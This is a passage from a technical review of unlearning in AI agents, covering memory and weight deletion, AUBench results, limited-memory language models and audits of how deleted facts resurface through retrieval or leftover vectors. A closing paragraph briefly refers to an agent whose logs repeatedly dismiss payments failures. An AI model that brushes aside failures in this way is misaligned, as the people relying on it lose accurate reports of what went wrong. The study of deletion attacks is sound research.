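| Original agent | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory step only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weight step only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both steps | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Using both steps gave the best result in every column, but the weight step alone caused nearly all the drop in accuracy on forgotten questions. Adding the memory step lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points. If text left in memory had restored the forgotten answers, accuracy on those questions should have been much higher when only the weights were changed. The memory step had a clearer effect on the attack.

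The memory step cleaned the store. Accuracy from memory on the forgotten MedQA questions fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained ones went from 54% to 56%. The whole agent still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, but this result is harder to interpret because a good medical model can answer many exam questions it has never seen. Finding out how many would require testing a model trained without these questions.

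The paper includes a "retraining oracle" in a test on a second dataset, MedMCQA. The oracle rebuilt only the memory, using the retained records, and left the model's weights unchanged, so it can't show whether SBU's weights resemble those of a model that never learned the questions. The attack scored 0.500 on SBU and 0.502 on the oracle, and accuracy on the forgotten questions was 71% and 72%, respectively. Rebuilding the memory alone therefore did about as well as SBU, which weakens the case for also changing the weights. The attack had little to detect on this dataset anyway, since it scored only 0.549 on the original agent and 0.508 after plain gradient ascent.

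### Unlearned models with memory and search

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) test what happens when a model that has unlearned some facts is put back into an agent. Their benchmark, AUBench, uses the 200 invented authors from TOFU. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B first learned about all 200, then unlearned ten through gradient difference, the KL penalty or NPO. Each unlearned model answered questions alone, with entries from a Mem0 memory, with a search tool that covered a fixed set of local pages, and with both memory and search.

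The score is token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The score depends on wording as well as facts. If the reference is "her father was a lawyer" and the model answers "her father was a baker", the answer is wrong but scores 80% because four of its five words match.

The first figure in each cell is the score on the 200 questions about forgotten authors, and the second is the score on 3,800 questions about the other authors. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 and 50.2, and Qwen scored 43.6 and 43.4.

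| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL penalty | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
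| Qwen, KL penalty | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

NPO had the largest effect on Llama alone. It reduced the score on authors the model was meant to forget from 49.8% to 27.0%, but it also reduced the score on authors the model was meant to remember from 50.2% to 34.4%. Gradient difference lowered the score on the remembered authors by only 1.5 points, but it lowered the score on the forgotten authors by only 6.3 points.

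Memory raised the forgotten authors' scores in five of the six rows, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it restored access to the facts. That depends on whether the memory contained them, and the paper is inconsistent about this. According to its description of the search pages, they covered all 200 authors, and the memory came from the same profiles. But according to the notes on its overview diagram, neither the memory nor the search pages ever held the forgotten fact.

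The scores fit the diagram better. Memory raised the average score by 21.9 points on retained authors but only 4.1 on forgotten authors. If the store had held facts about both groups, the gains should have been similar. A small gain is possible without facts about the forgotten authors, because the model can learn from entries about other authors how the reference answers are worded.

One published example gives mixed evidence on whether the search pages and memory had information on an author Qwen had been made to unlearn. Qwen was asked about this author, Raven Marais, whose mother was a zoologist. With search, it described a different author's childhood, as it might if the pages had nothing on Marais. With memory, it correctly mentioned the zoologist mother, whom it had left out when answering without search or memory. Either the memory did contain Marais, or entries about other authors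 prompted Qwen to use something that unlearning had left in its weights. The second would be a form of backflow that searching the store could not reveal.

Separating these explanations would require giving the same memory to a model that had never learned about the ten authors. The researchers describe such a control as part of the benchmark but report no scores for it. They also didn't test the original models with memory.

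The results with search are no better evidence of forgetting, because search lowered the scores on both groups in all six rows. It mostly made the agents worse at answering. After gradient difference, Qwen gave an empty answer to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors when it had the search tool. Empty answers don't reveal the facts, but a broken agent could give them without having forgotten anything.

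The experiment does show that testing the model alone can give misleading results. The KL penalty gave Qwen its lowest score on forgotten authors when the model answered alone and its highest when it had both memory and search. Search can't explain the rise, because this agent used it in only 0.5% of cases. This is another reason for the payments team to repeat its release test with everything connected.

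### Keeping facts out of the weights

Backflow requires two places that can hold the same fact, and a limited-memory language model is designed to have only one. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* and trained models with up to 382 million weights on Wikipedia.

First, a language model marked the facts in the text and turned each into an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, date of birth) → 15 August 1769. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries. The new model then trained on the marked text with one change to the usual objective:

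loss = −Σ log π(token | earlier text), over all tokens except the looked-up values

The model therefore processes each value during training and is rewarded for predicting the lookup, but not for predicting the value. In use, it writes a query such as "Napoleon, date of birth". The system finds the closest entry by cosine similarity and inserts its value, and the model continues the sentence. To delete a fact, somebody removes its entry.

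Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, train a model called Co-LMLM to produce a marker where a fact should go, instead of writing a query. The system then searches with the model's hidden state at that marker. Each database entry has a vector as its key and a short stretch of ordinary text as its value, so facts no longer have to fit into three parts. During training, a second loss term pulls the hidden state at each fact towards the representation of a question that the fact answers.

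A version of Co-LMLM with 360 million weights answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model of the same size and training. With its database switched off, it scored 0.5%.

For the TOFU test, the researchers added the invented authors' biographies to the database and trained the model on the TOFU questions with the facts marked. They then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors without further training. On TOFU's statistical test, the resulting model did not differ significantly from one never trained on those authors, and it lost none of its measured utility. Applying NPO to an ordinary model of the same size reduced its utility and damaged its answers about authors who were not meant to be forgotten. Zhao and colleagues had obtained a similar result with the earlier design.

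These results show that the models depend on the database, but their weights still seem to hold some facts. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, Co-LMLM scored 50.6% with the database and 17.3% without it. An ordinary model scored 18.9%, so Co-LMLM's weights seem to hold about as much as an ordinary model's on these questions. On T-REx, where the model completes a factual statement, Co-LMLM without its database trailed the ordinary model by more, 33.3% to 50.5%.

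### Where a surviving answer comes from

If a model still gives the right answer after a deletion, the answer may come from its weights or from another entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separate the two by asking each question in three conditions:

- with the fact in the database and retrieval on;
- with the fact deleted and retrieval on;
- with the fact deleted and retrieval off.

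A correct answer in the third condition counts as leakage from the weights. An answer that is correct in the second condition but not the third must have depended on retrieval. Each deletion removed the entry and every version of it that used another name for the subject, relation or value.

The audit covered the released 382-million-weight model from Zhao and colleagues, with its original database and twelve small ones built to make deletion harder. Over 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights in only 0.11%. Retrieval brought back far more, and the amount depended on what else was in the database:

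| Database | What it contains | Right before deletion | Right after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Facts from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | Each fact once | 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Each fact under other names only | 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Also similar facts with different answers | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Also other facts with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% |

In one Noise database, the deletion removed the entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. It left another entry that gave the city as the seat of the US government, because that entry has a different subject and relation, and the model answered correctly from it. The wording of the question made little difference, with between 6.1% and 9.9% of the deleted answers surviving across six styles of prompt.

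The 13.6% average understates how often retrieval can bring back a deleted answer. In the Noise database about countries, it did so in 35% of tests. The average also includes a Noise database about politicians, from which the model could answer almost nothing even before the deletion, so there was little to bring back.

The audit's system was set to return the nearest entry even when none was similar enough to the query, which probably raised these figures. Co-LMLM's system returns nothing in that case, which is safer after a deletion.

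The 0.11% for the weights may be too low. Zhao and colleagues found that their 382-million-weight model still completed 38.5% of T-REx statements correctly with the database disabled. Some of those answers are easy to guess from the sentence, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the audit's settings also make the model more likely to look facts up, and when retrieval is off, a lookup can return "unknown", which may make the model less likely to give an answer stored in its weights. Testing an ordinary model of the same size on the same questions would show how much leakage the method can detect.

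If the weights hold nothing and every version of the entry is gone, the model is equivalent to one whose database never contained the entry, and anyone could still work out the capital from the remaining entry. That inference may be acceptable for a corrected fact but not for a secret, as with the implied secrets in MemCut. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting every entry within a certain similarity of the target, though this risks removing unrelated facts.

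### Stored vectors that depend on one another

Moving memory out of the weights makes deletion simple only if the stored items are independent. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested a system whose stored items depend on each other. It keeps the model's weights fixed and records which vectors computed from a conversation belong to each exchange. To delete an exchange, it excludes those vectors and recalculates how much each remaining vector counts.

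The model then revealed fewer deleted answers than when a prompt only told it to forget them. But an attacker could still distinguish some edited memories from memories that had never stored the exchange. Later vectors can carry traces of the exchange unless the system recomputes them without it. The same is true when a passage is cut from a model's cache.

Co-LMLM's database may have a milder form of this problem. Each key is a hidden state that the model computed while reading a document, so it may encode facts stated earlier in that document. Deleting one fact's entry leaves the keys of later facts unchanged. The model receives only an entry's text, not its key, so the risk is mainly that someone with a copy of the database could extract information about the deleted fact from those keys.

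The payments belief would also be hard to keep in a database of this kind because it is closer to a habit than to a fact with a short answer. It suits ROME badly for the same reason. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the database after further training of the model. If the team trained a limited-memory model on its agent's logs without masking anything, training would reward the model for predicting every dismissal of a payments failure, and the belief would still end up in the weights.
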